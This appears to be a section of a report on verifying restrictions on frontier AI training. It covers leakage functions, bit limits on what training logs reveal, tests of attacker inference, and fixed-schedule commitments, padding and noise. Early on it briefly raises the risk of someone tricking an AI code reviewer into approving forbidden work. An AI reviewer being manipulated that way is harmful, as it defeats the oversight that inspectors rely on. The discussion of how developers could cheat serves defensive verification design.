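Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive facts that the company can't share publicly. The company instead gives outside evaluators deep access to its information, and a team from METR has access similar to an employee's. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also read a private version of a report the company had published.

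A developer can therefore accept that a verifier knows its cluster size and still object to a public log that reveals it. If only the verifier sees such information, everyone else has to trust the verifier's judgment, which Cotra criticises. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if the assessment couldn't happen otherwise.

This arrangement fails when the verifier is a rival state, because the developer has to assume that anything the verifier learns will reach the developer's competitors in that country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a possible solution for code reviews, in which an AI system reads everything and outputs only findings about compliance, so human inspectors never see the proprietary details. Scher notes that inspectors would still need to know that the right review takes place every time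 and that nobody can trick the AI system into approving forbidden work.

### Writing down the permitted leak

Cryptographers use a leakage function to list everything a scheme may reveal to an observer. Leakage functions became a standard tool in research on searchable encryption, which lets a user store encrypted documents on a server and search them without revealing the search word to the server.

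In a typical scheme, the user turns the word into a coded token, and the server uses the token to find the matching encrypted documents. The search reveals to the server which documents match and whether the user has sent the same token before, but not the word itself. A leakage function would list both facts, along with the number of documents and their sizes.

To prove that nothing else leaks, cryptographers describe a program called a simulator. The simulator receives only the output of the leakage function and has to produce a fake version of everything the server sees:

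real view of the secret data ≈ Simulator(L(secret data))

Here *L* is the leakage function, and ≈ means that no practical test can tell the two sides apart. If the simulator can produce a convincing fake without the documents, the real view can't contain anything about them beyond what *L* allows.

Key transparency applies the same idea to a log. A messaging service keeps a directory of its users' encryption keys and regularly commits to it, so that it can't secretly give someone a false key. SEEMless, a 2019 design, has a leakage function that allows observers to learn how many entries the service adds in each period. Someone who looks up a user also learns a little about that user's history, such as how many times the key has changed. Parakeet, a 2023 successor, adapted the approach for large messaging services and proposed a way to clear out old entries.

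A training log resembles such a directory, because it also consists of regular commitments and occasional proofs. Its leakage function needs a separate list for each observer. A strict one might look like this:

```
The public learns:
    that the developer takes part in the scheme
    one 32-byte root, sent every day at midnight
    one overall result every three months

The verifier also learns:
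    the number of registered chips, once a month
    whether total computation is within the limit, once a month
    one combined result for each week's challenges

The chip vendor learns:
    which chip models and driver versions the developer uses
```

Anything missing from an observer's list must not affect what that observer sees. Suppose a restart delays the midnight root by four minutes. A simulator without information about the restart would send its fake root on time, so the observer could tell it from the real one. The scheme would then reveal more than the list allows, and the designer would have to fix the delay or add it to the list.

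The claim by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fails the same test. A simulator given only a model's layers and approximate scale would have to make up the arrival times of 100,000 links. Those inputs don't reveal that each step took 20 seconds or that the run stopped 60 times, so anyone who had watched the real log could recognise the fake.

The function must also cover unusual events, such as a failed check, a late record or the end of the scheme, because an observer is likely to learn the most at those moments.

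An agreement should also state which runs enter the log. Scher cites an analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of their technical innovations took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Exempting small runs would therefore keep many research ideas out of the log. That would suit an agreement that limits large models, but not one that restricts research.

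A permitted leak can still do harm. In searchable encryption, suppose a search matches 1,532 emails and the server already knows roughly what the emails contain. If only one likely search word appears in exactly that many emails, the server can identify the word from the count alone. In 2015, cryptographers demonstrated attacks of this kind on a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. After specifying what a system may reveal in a leakage function, the designer still has to find out how much an observer can infer from it.

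### How much a count can carry

A simple calculation gives an upper limit. If an observer sees only the number of records in a period, and that number can be anything from 0 to *n*, there are *n* + 1 possible observations. They can carry at most

bits per window = log₂(n + 1)

where a window is the period over which the observer gets one count. Each bit can settle one yes-or-no question. Over *w* windows, the limit is *w* × log₂(*n* + 1), because the observer can combine the counts.

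The table applies this to a run with a step every 20 seconds. The observer sees the total for each window but not the times within it.

| Length of window | Largest count | Limit per window | Limit over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 | 5.0 bits | 21,400 bits |
| 1 hour | 180 | 7.5 bits | 5,400 bits |
| 1 day | 4,320 | 12.1 bits | 362 bits |
| 30 days | 129,600 | 17.0 bits | 17 bits |

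A longer window can reveal slightly more information, but there are far fewer windows, so the total falls steeply. If the number of records is always the same, only one observation is possible, and the limit is log₂ 1, or zero bits.

Windows usually leak much less than the limit because most are predictable. Suppose 95 percent of ten-minute windows contain all 30 records and the rest contain anything from 0 to 29. The average window then leaks at most about 0.5 bits instead of 5. The limit is still useful for security because it holds even if an employee deliberately changes the counts to send a message. At 12 bits a day, an employee could send a 256-bit encryption key in 22 days.

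The limit applies only to what the designer has counted. If the observer also sees when one record arrives, to the nearest second within a ten-minute window, that adds at most log₂ 600, or about 9.2 bits. Message lengths and signing keys add more.

These numbers are tiny compared with a model's weights. Those of Llama 3.1 take up about 6.5 trillion bits, which would take some 25 million years to send at 21,400 bits a month. But many business secrets are tiny too. Whether a competitor has started training its next model takes one bit to convey. The week of a launch takes three bits, if it must fall within the next eight weeks. The size of a cluster of between 1,000 and about a million chips, to within a factor of two, takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. One day's count can carry all three facts.

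An observation with *K* possible values can make an attacker at most *K* times as likely to guess a secret correctly. One bit (*K* = 2) can turn an even chance into certainty, but 12 bits (*K* = 4,096) would still leave an attacker with practically no chance of guessing a random 256-bit key, unless someone was using the log to send it. The secrets at risk from an honest developer's log are therefore those with few possible answers.

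The number of bits in a disclosure also doesn't measure its value. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company discloses six shares that add up to 100 percent. Rounded to whole percentages, the shares have about 97 million possible combinations, so each disclosure carries at most 26.5 bits, and a year of fortnightly reports carries at most 690. Ten-minute counts could carry 30 times as much in a month, but a competitor might well find the shares more valuable.

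Small disclosures also accumulate across reports. Dean and Larsen's auditors draw 30 descriptions for each report, so a project that uses 1 percent of the sampled compute has a 26 percent chance of appearing in any one report. Its chance of appearing at least once in 26 reports is more than 99.9 percent. A designer should therefore set the limit on disclosure for the whole life of the log, not for a single window.

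### Testing what an attacker can learn

The bit limit is a ceiling, and the real leak may be far below it. To find out how much an attacker can actually learn, a designer can simulate the scheme's logs from training runs whose details are known. The test has five steps:

1. Collect the timelines of past runs, including start times, step times, crashes, cluster sizes and overlapping projects.
2. Work out which records the scheme would have produced, and keep only what a particular observer would see.
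3. Give an attacker the public information available at the time, and ask for estimates of the cluster size, the number of restarts and the number of projects.
4. Give the same attacker the log, and ask for new estimates.
5. Compare both sets of estimates with the truth, and count only the improvement as leakage.

The attacker can be a team of specialists or a program. It should know how the scheme works, because the designs are public. It should also get as long a log as a real observer would have, which may be a year of entries.

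Testing the attack on timelines with artificial crashes can make it look much better than it is. If the designer generates crashes at random using Llama 3's failure rate, and the attacker assumes the same rate, chance is the only source of error in the attacker's estimates of cluster size. Real failure rates vary widely between clusters, which adds error that this test would miss.

Real timelines are therefore better, but published papers mostly give totals and averages, so a developer's own records would be the best source. The attacker should practise on some clusters and be tested on others, ideally another developer's, because the Wi-Fi attack in *FLARE* did worse on unfamiliar sources.

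To score the estimates, the designer can ask the attacker for probabilities instead of single numbers. If the attacker gave the true answer a probability of *p₀* before seeing the log and *p₁* afterwards, then

gain = log₂(p₁ / p₀)

This gives the leak in bits, so the designer can compare it with the ceiling. These results are invented:

| Question | Probability of the true answer before | Probability afterwards | Gain |
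|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's total number of chips, to within a factor of two | 80% | 80% | 0 bits |
| Size of the cluster used for one run, to within a factor of two | 12.5% | 50% | 2.0 bits |
| Restarts in a month, to within ten | 10% | 90% | 3.2 bits |
| Number of current runs | 20% | 80% | 2.0 bits |

The attacker already knew the first answer fairly well, so that knowledge didn't come from the log. A gain can also be negative, for instance if frequent restarts make a small experimental cluster look large.

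A single run is weak evidence, so the designer should average the gain over many runs. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, the average of 30 independent runs has a standard error of about 0.3 bits. If the attackers' probabilities are well calibrated, their average gain can't exceed the log's bit limit. A higher average would suggest that the attackers' first estimates were poor or that the log contained something the designer forgot to count.

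A low score does not prove that the log is safe, because a cleverer attacker might do better later. The designer should also hide some forbidden training in the simulated runs and check that the verifier still finds it, because otherwise a log with no records would get the best score.

### What outsiders already know

Whether the test is fair depends on what the attackers know when they make their first estimates. If they have too little public information, the test counts facts that anyone could have found as leaks from the log. If they already have private information, the test understates how much the log reveals.

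Financial information gives a rough idea of a company's total compute. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it went to chips, it would pay for about 2.3 million running throughout the quarter at $2 per chip-hour, or about 1.1 million at $4. Neither estimate shows how many chips were used for any one model.

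Filings also have gaps. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing doesn't show how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually. When they wrote, Anthropic hadn't filed its contracts for computing power with those firms either. They want the US financial regulator to ask for more disclosure. If it does, outsiders will be able to make better estimates and will learn less from a verification log.

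A sensible starting point for an attacker would be Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading developers use, including capacity they rent from other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how it makes these estimates, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says they cover research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at about 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. The upper figure is one and a half times the lower, and this estimate also covers the whole company.

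Analysts can estimate how much power a data centre can draw from satellite images of its cooling equipment and electrical connections. If a site can draw 150 megawatts, and each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, the site can support about 100,000 chips. But the images can't show whether the chips work on one run or twenty, or when a run crashed. A log is likely to add the most information on these questions.

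Developers' own statements can narrow the possibilities considerably. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Anthropic's chief science officer. At the speed of the H100 chips that trained Llama 3, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 48,000 chips for 60 days. An attacker who knew this could rule out many larger combinations of cluster size and training time before seeing a log, but would still learn more from a running total that revealed the exact figure.

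Public knowledge can change within weeks. In November 2026, OpenAI published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predict text. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's equivalent in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that AI companies rarely share such data. A test should give attackers only the information that was public on a fixed date, because a fact that a company announces in December may have been a serious leak in June.

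If the log is public and permanent, the designer should run the test a second time and also give the attackers facts likely to come out later, such as the number of training tokens. Differential privacy, which adds noise to published figures, aims to limit how much each record contributes to what an attacker can learn, whatever else the attacker knows.

Rival states start with more information than companies do. Scher lists financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring, intercepted communications and human sources among the tools governments could use to find secret projects. A log might add little to what a rival state already knows, but its intelligence agencies are unlikely to tell a test's designers how much they know. The designers could give the attackers some plausible secrets, such as the size of the main cluster, and see how much more they can work out from the log.

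It is unclear whether anyone has run a test like this on training logs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues support their claim about layers and scale with an argument, not an experiment. The closest published experiments, by Shuvo and colleagues and by Kimpson, used radio messages and electric current instead of logs. A developer may have tested its own logs privately, and any developer with records of past runs could do so now, before agreeing to publish any hashes.

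## Hiding the pattern with fixed schedules, padding, batching and noise

An observer can infer a training run's pattern from a log because events in the run trigger the records. A designer can break that link by sending records on a fixed schedule, or weaken it with padding, delays, larger batches or random noise. For hashes, a fixed schedule is the strongest remedy and adds some of the least overhead. Disguising traffic that carries real data, such as web pages or answers to users, adds far more.

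### One root at every tick

In the LessWrong exchange about hashes of AI agents' work, the user who questioned sjadler's worry also suggested a way around it. The company would keep a private log that it could only add to, and every 50 milliseconds it would publish a short signed value committing to the log's current state, whether or not anything had happened. To disclose an incident later, it would reveal the relevant entries with a zero-knowledge proof that they were in the log at the time. The user had apparently checked the idea only with ChatGPT, but the basic mechanism is sound.

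A signed root takes up 96 bytes, 32 for the root and 64 for a common type of signature. At 20 roots a second, the company would publish 1.73 million a day, or about 166 megabytes. A training log needs far fewer. If each step takes 20 seconds, one root a minute is enough for most purposes and adds up to 138 kilobytes a day. A root is the same length whether it covers no entries or a million, so roots for quiet periods take up no more space than roots for busy ones.

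The root has to change even when the log doesn't, or an observer could spot idle periods from repeated values. *FlashProve-Next* deals with a similar problem in records of a model's answers. An empty answer produces a tree of only standard padding, whose root would always be the same, so the system mixes a new 256-bit random value into every root.

The developer also has to send each root on time. If the machine that builds the tree takes a few milliseconds longer when there are many entries, the delay reveals how busy the log is. The developer can avoid this by finishing each root early and having a separate machine send it at the next scheduled time.

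A fixed schedule also helps the verifier. If a log has an entry for every training step and no entries arrive for ten minutes, the verifier can't tell whether the cluster has crashed or the developer has switched off the recording. On a fixed schedule, a root is due in either case, so a missing one always means something is wrong with the recording system. Cankaya relies on the same effect with network taps. An attacker who disables the verifier's taps also has to forge their hashes, because the verifier would notice if the hashes stopped.

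A root that arrives on time doesn't prove that the developer is recording everything, because a dishonest developer could sign empty roots on schedule. The verifier still needs network taps, inspections or a count of chip-hours to show that the log is complete.

A fixed schedule can still reveal outages. If the sending machine is in the same building as the cluster, a power cut stops both, and anyone watching can infer that training there has stopped. The developer can put the sender elsewhere, with its own power and a second internet connection. The link from the cluster to the sender then needs the same protection as the log, because someone who taps it would see the original pattern. The schedule also has to start before the first run and continue between runs, or its first and last roots would reveal when the runs began and ended.

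### Filler and fixed slots

If a root hides the number of entries, the verifier has no list from which to pick one at random. An ordinary Merkle proof would also reveal roughly how many entries the tree holds. The developer can solve both problems by giving every tree the same number of slots and putting filler in the empty ones.

Suppose the developer sends one root an hour, and each tree has 1,024 slots. A run with 20-second steps fills 180 of them, and five such runs fill 900. Either way, every proof contains ten hashes, and the verifier can pick any slot number from 1 to 1,024. Any entries beyond 1,024 wait for the next tree.

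Each filler slot needs its own random value, because a proof includes the hashes of neighbouring branches. If all filler were identical, an observer would recognise the hash of an empty branch. *FlashProve-Next* adds a new random value to every leaf as well as to the root. The developer can generate these values from one secret key instead of storing millions of them.

The LessWrong user suggested hashes of random strings as filler. That would hide the number of entries from the public, but a verifier shouldn't accept it. Encrypted data looks random, so a developer could commit to an encrypted checkpoint from a forbidden run and, if challenged, present it as a random string. Filler should have a fixed form:

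c = H(r ‖ "filler" ‖ slot number)

Because the commitment is binding, the developer can't open a checkpoint as filler, or the reverse. When filler has to be large, as in network traffic, the developer can generate it from a short seed with a public function. The evaluation environment can then regenerate it and confirm that nothing is hidden in it.

This proves what is in the slot, but not what the chips were doing at the time. A developer could run a forbidden job for half an hour and truthfully commit to filler. To catch this, the verifier has to compare the real entries with the available chip time. If an hour has only 90 real entries, each for a 20-second step, they cover 30 minutes, and the developer has to show that the chips were idle or doing something else for the other 30. The evaluation environment can do this calculation and report only whether all the chip time is accounted for.

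Filler also means that fewer of the verifier's challenges open real entries. If 180 of 1,024 slots are real, the verifier needs about 18,200 challenges to open 3,200 real entries, enough for a 96 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 0.1 percent of real entries. The extra challenges add little work, since checking a filler slot takes one hash and a short proof. But the verifier must not learn which opened slots held filler, because it could use their share to estimate the developer's activity.

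### What happened to cheaper padding

Adding a little random filler instead of filling every slot rarely hides the number of real entries if observers know the average amount added. If a developer makes 4,320 real entries a day and adds about 500 dummies at random, an observer can subtract 500 from the total and be off by only about 22, or half a percent.

Researchers have tested many such compromises against website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper tries to identify the site behind encrypted web traffic from the size, timing and direction of packets. In *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (2012), Dyer, Coull and colleagues tested nine countermeasures. The attacker had to say which of 128 known websites a person had visited, so a random guess would be right less than 1 percent of the time. The best attack was right more than 80 percent of the time against every countermeasure.

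One countermeasure padded every packet to the maximum size. This added 58 percent to the traffic but reduced the best attack's accuracy only from about 99 to 90 percent. The padding hid the length of each packet, but not the number of packets, the total time or the bursts of data. With two possible websites, an attack that used only the total traffic in each direction was right 98 percent of the time.

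Dyer and colleagues then simulated BuFLO, which sends packets of equal size at equal intervals for a minimum time. The setting that added the least traffic still nearly doubled it, and the best attack remained 27.3 percent accurate. The strongest setting reduced this to 5.1 percent but multiplied the traffic by about five. At the setting with the least added traffic, packets still stopped when the page had finished loading. The slow, fixed rate widened the differences in total time between short and long pages, which raised the accuracy of an attack based only on total time from 9.9 to 27.3 percent. A training log on a fixed schedule would have the same weakness if its entries stopped when the run ended.

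Later defences tried to place filler more cleverly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) is fairly positive about this approach, known as adaptive padding, and credits it with substantial protection at moderate cost. (Tor is a network that relays web traffic through several computers to hide who is visiting which site.) But newer attacks have overtaken some of the defences it lists. Khajavi and Wang (2025), in *Lightening the Load*, compiled the strongest published attack on each defence:

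| Defence | Method | Accuracy of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | Dummy packets in quiet periods | 96.6% |
| FRONT | Random dummy packets, mostly near the start | 95.9% |
| RegulaTor | Reshapes the busiest parts of the traffic | 67.4% |
| Tamaraw | Fixed rates, with a proven limit on any attack | 25.3% |

A November 2026 experiment suggests why random dummies fail. In *Local Order Matters*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a very small neural network on an ordinary processor to recognise 95 websites from the direction of each packet, without any timing. It identified 94.1 percent of visits without a defence and 54.2 percent with FRONT. When they shuffled the packets within each visit and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 7.6 percent, even though the number of packets in each direction was the same. FRONT had disguised the totals but left much of the order intact.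 The network also needed a long record, and was right only 27.6 percent of the time when given just the first 1,000 packets.

These results don't transfer directly to training logs. Dyer and colleagues trained their attacks on 16 labelled visits to each website, and Xu and colleagues used 350, while an observer would have few labelled logs from AI developers. But a training log grows for months, while a page loads in seconds, so each log gives an observer much more data.

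The reasoning behind Tamaraw's proven limit applies to any disguise. Suppose 20 equally likely histories would produce the same log, and five of them involve the same secret project. If no other explanation covers as many, an observer can do no better than guess that project, and will be right 25 percent of the time. With a fixed schedule and enough slots, all histories produce the same pattern of records, so the observer learns nothing from the pattern.

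Khajavi and Wang use this principle to reduce Tamaraw's overhead. Their version starts at a conservative rate for all websites, then switches to a more efficient rate shared by a group of similar sites. At its most private settings, no attack can be right more than 30 percent of the time. At its most efficient settings, it reduces total overhead by 99 percentage points. A data centre that can't send filler at its peak rate all year could similarly choose among three or four fixed rates and change only once a quarter. Observers would learn which rate it had chosen, but not how busy it was each day.

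### Holding packets back

The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose already has a buffer that holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, to stop a dishonest developer from sending secret messages by slightly changing the gaps between packets. In their example, a 10-millisecond window on a link of 100 gigabits a second has room for about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. The developer could still send about 19 bits per window by varying the number of packets, and much more by varying the order in which packets from different connections leave. The paper therefore suggests giving each connection a fixed number of packets per window, in a fixed order.

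The buffer alone does almost nothing to hide an honest developer's traffic. Every packet still leaves within about 10 milliseconds, so the hourly total is the same. Sending a fixed number of packets on each connection hides more, because a user who is reading an answer produces the same traffic as one who is receiving it. But the total still changes as connections open and close. If 100,000 users are connected in the afternoon and 40,000 at night, the traffic and the number of hashes both fall by 60 percent. To hide that, the data centre would have to keep 60,000 dummy connections open all night.

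A less demanding solution would be to trigger hashes by time instead of by packet count. If the device hashed whatever had passed in each 10-millisecond window, it would send 100 hashes a second at any level of traffic, or 276 megabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues don't suggest this for normal use, although their extreme example of one hash per month also groups packets by time. Each hash would need a new random value so that the hashes of empty windows would differ. The two sides could generate it with the coin-flip protocol that the device already uses, so neither side could hide a message in it. This scheme would hide the traffic volume from anyone who sees only the hashes, but not from someone watching the data centre's internet connection.

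Cankaya's system overview allows random delays, but these may not hide a crash or the run's step time. Suppose a run makes 180 records an hour, and the developer's equipment delays each by a random time of up to an hour. A ten-minute crash removes 30 records. The delays spread this loss over more than an hour, but the most affected hour is still about 29 records short, while chance alone would typically change the count by about eight. An observer would probably notice the shortfall. The delays also have little effect on long averages, so the observer could still measure the step time over a few days.

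Outsiders can also see failures. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the device could add "pseudo-failures" that outsiders can't tell from real ones, to drown out messages that a developer sends by faking failures. These could also hide how often an honest developer's machines break down, but only if the daily total is constant. They estimate that 200,000 chips would have 96 failures a day. If the device added an average of 96 more a day at random, an observer could subtract that average and be off by about 14 failures instead of 10. If it added just enough to reach 150 every day, the total would reveal the real number only if it exceeded 150. Unlike dummy hashes, though, each pseudo-failure interrupts a real user.

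### How many packets to put under one hash

Larger batches mean fewer records, but the verifier has to recompute more when it challenges one. The table shows this tradeoff for the extreme case from Cankaya and colleagues, in which 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second and each frame holds one token. The storage figure in the first row is theirs, and the other figures are new calculations that leave out the time needed to read users' prompts.

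| One hash covers | Hashes stored per year | Chip time to recompute one hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 200 petabytes | 0.0005 seconds |
| 100 frames | 2 petabytes | 0.05 seconds |
| 1 second of traffic | 1 gigabyte | 28 hours |
| 1 hour of traffic | 280 kilobytes | 100,000 hours |
| 30 days of traffic | about 400 bytes | 72 million hours |

At two dollars per chip-hour, checking a single monthly hash would cost $144 million, because one plain hash covers the whole batch. If the device computed a Merkle root instead, the verifier could check any one of the month's 5 × 10¹⁴ frames using a proof of 49 hashes, or about 1.6 kilobytes. The device can build the tree as the frames pass, keeping only one unfinished hash per level. Cankaya mentions a related idea, in which the taps sign the roots of growing Merkle trees so that the developer can't drop commitments before they reach the verifier.

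Very small batches are unsafe without a random value, because the verifier can guess their contents. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip can try about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, which is enough to guess any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or many frames under each hash.

In training, the number of steps in each batch also determines how much data the developer has to keep. Saving an 810-gigabyte model after every hundredth step instead of every step cuts storage from 3.5 petabytes a day to 35 terabytes. However, larger batches take more compute to repeat. On 16,384 chips, repeating one 20-second step takes 91 chip-hours, and repeating 100 takes 9,100. In AFTUNE, Jin and colleagues save some storage without making the blocks larger, by recording the edge between neighbouring blocks only once.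 A model with eight groups of layers then needs nine recorded edges per step instead of 16.

### The time a late commitment gives a cheat

A developer can change a record until it commits to it. Suppose a developer diverts its cluster to a forbidden job for six hours. To hide this, it needs records of six hours of innocent training. Those records have to pass if the verifier repeats the computation, so the developer has to do the innocent training at some point.

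If commitments are due every 30 days, the developer can catch up later. A cluster that runs 1 percent faster than the developer admits gains 7.2 hours in 30 days, enough to make up for the forbidden job. The developer would then spread the steps evenly over the month in its records. If commitments are due every hour, the same 7.2 hours is split into 720 fragments of 36 seconds. To use each one, the developer would have to move one model out of the chips' memory and another in, which might well take longer than 36 seconds.

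A late commitment also lets the developer choose what to report, for example by training two versions of a model and committing only to the one that looks better or breaks fewer rules. In *OVIG*, the provider commits to the training process only after it has finished, but the starting model, data order, random seeds and settings are fixed beforehand. Each step therefore has only one correct result, which limits this choice. But fixing these inputs does not reveal what else the machines did before the commitment was due.

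*Training Witnesses* takes the opposite approach and adds a signed link to its chain at every training step. Recording each step also determines whether the previous one will be checked. If it won't be, the developer can delete that step's saved data immediately, so committing at every step also saves storage. On a model with about 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A rival state would be unlikely to accept the practical version, which depends on a disguised program on the developer's own machine that the developer can't alter or imitate.

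A design can combine prompt commitments with a public log that reveals little. The developer could send a root every minute to a sealed device on its premises, much like the mailbox at an enrichment plant, and the device could publish one combined root at midnight. The developer would have only a minute to prepare a false record, and the public would see one value a day. In an overview, Cankaya asks whether a verifier's representative of this kind should be close to the developer's facility or inside it. The developer would need to check everything that leaves the device, as it does with the network taps.

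### Adding noise to the counts

Sometimes the records themselves must be sent, and filling every time slot would use a lot of resources. *DP-Sync* (Wang, Bater and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for encrypted databases. In its example, a building's sensors upload a record whenever someone passes. The building's manager can't read the records but sees uploads at 7:00:00, 7:00:10 and 7:00:20. If only the third floor has three sensors ten seconds' walk apart, the manager knows the person went there.

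The paper's system limits such inferences with differential privacy. For any two histories that differ by one record, the probability of what the observer sees under one history is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. A smaller ε means more privacy. At the paper's default ε of 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so seeing the uploads can't make the observer much more confident that any single record exists.

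The paper's timer method uploads at fixed intervals but varies the amount:

1. Store new records locally until the interval ends, and count them.
2. Add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is usually close to zero but occasionally large. Its typical size is 1/ε, or two records at the default setting.
3. Upload that many records. If there aren't enough, add dummies. If there are too many, keep the rest for later.

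The threshold method uploads records once roughly a set number have arrived. It adds noise to the threshold and the count before comparing them, and adds more noise to the number of records it uploads. Both methods also upload a fixed number of records from time to time so that the backlog can't grow forever.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on a month of New York taxi trips, with 18,429 records in 43,200 minutes. In one of their two databases, the data more than doubled when they uploaded something every minute. The timer added only 5 percent and left an average backlog of 11 records, while the threshold method added 12 percent and left a backlog of three.

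Checkpoint commitments are a harder case. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 33 minutes for 60 days and uses the timer method once a day with ε = 0.5. It has about 43 new checkpoints a day and might send 41 commitments one day and 46 the next. An observer can't tell whether one particular checkpoint exists, but that is not what most observers want to know. They want to know about outages and runs, which affect many checkpoints at once. When a secret involves *l* linked records, the guarantee weakens to a factor of e^(*l*ε):

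| Secret | Linked checkpoints | Total privacy loss, *l* × ε | Largest possible change in the observer's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| A six-hour outage | 11 | 5.5 | 245 times |
| A day of training | 43 | 21.5 | 2 billion times |
| The whole run | 2,592 | 1,296 | No useful limit |

These are upper limits, but the actual leak is also large. If the observer takes any daily count below 38 to mean a six-hour outage, it will be wrong only about 3 percent of the time. Averaging over 60 days cancels most of the noise and gives the observer the checkpoint interval to within about half a minute.

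To hide the whole run with a total privacy loss of 0.5, the developer would need noise of typically about 5,200 commitments a day. It would send nothing on almost half the days and thousands of dummy commitments on the others. Sending one root a day on a fixed schedule would hide the run completely.

The threshold method is no better for checkpoints. If it tested the count every minute at the paper's default settings, noise alone would trigger an upload about every seven minutes, and the developer would send roughly ten dummies for each real checkpoint. The method works better for records that arrive more often, like the taxi trips, which came every 2.3 minutes on average.

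Noise can also weaken verification by delaying real records. For the daily timer, the formula in Wang and colleagues' paper gives a 95 percent chance that fewer than 54 checkpoints will be waiting from earlier days. In the worst case, that backlog is more than a day's worth of checkpoints, which gives a cheat extra time. The developer should therefore commit to every checkpoint on time, through a fixed-rate root, and add noise only to the numbers it publishes. Noise is most useful for totals that combine many small, unrelated projects, because it can hide each project without changing the total much.

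### Choosing a remedy

Fixed-rate roots with fixed slots are a good starting point for most training logs. The other methods are useful mainly when the parties have to send real data or want to publish totals.

| Remedy | Most useful for | What an observer can still see | Main cost | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One root at every tick | Any log of commitments | Failures of the sending machine | 138 kilobytes a day at one root a minute | Missing roots raise an alarm |
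| Fixed slots with standard filler | Hiding the number of entries when the verifier opens some | The share of filler, if replies reveal it | More challenges, most of them cheap | The verifier also has to account for chip time |
| Random filler at a known rate | Little on its own | Totals, order and duration | A few extra records | More challenges |
| A 10-millisecond buffer | Blocking deliberate signals | Traffic volume, restarts and connections | Slightly slower traffic | Little |
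| One hash for each time window | Network taps | Failures of the tap | 276 megabytes a day at 100 hashes a second | Busy windows take longer to recompute without a Merkle tree |
| Longer batches | Public logs fed by a sealed device on site | Changes in activity, if the number of batches varies | More recomputation without a Merkle tree | More time for false records, unless the device receives roots promptly |
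| Random noise | Published totals from many small projects | Long-run averages and whole runs | Dummies and a backlog | Late records, unless the developer commits to them separately |
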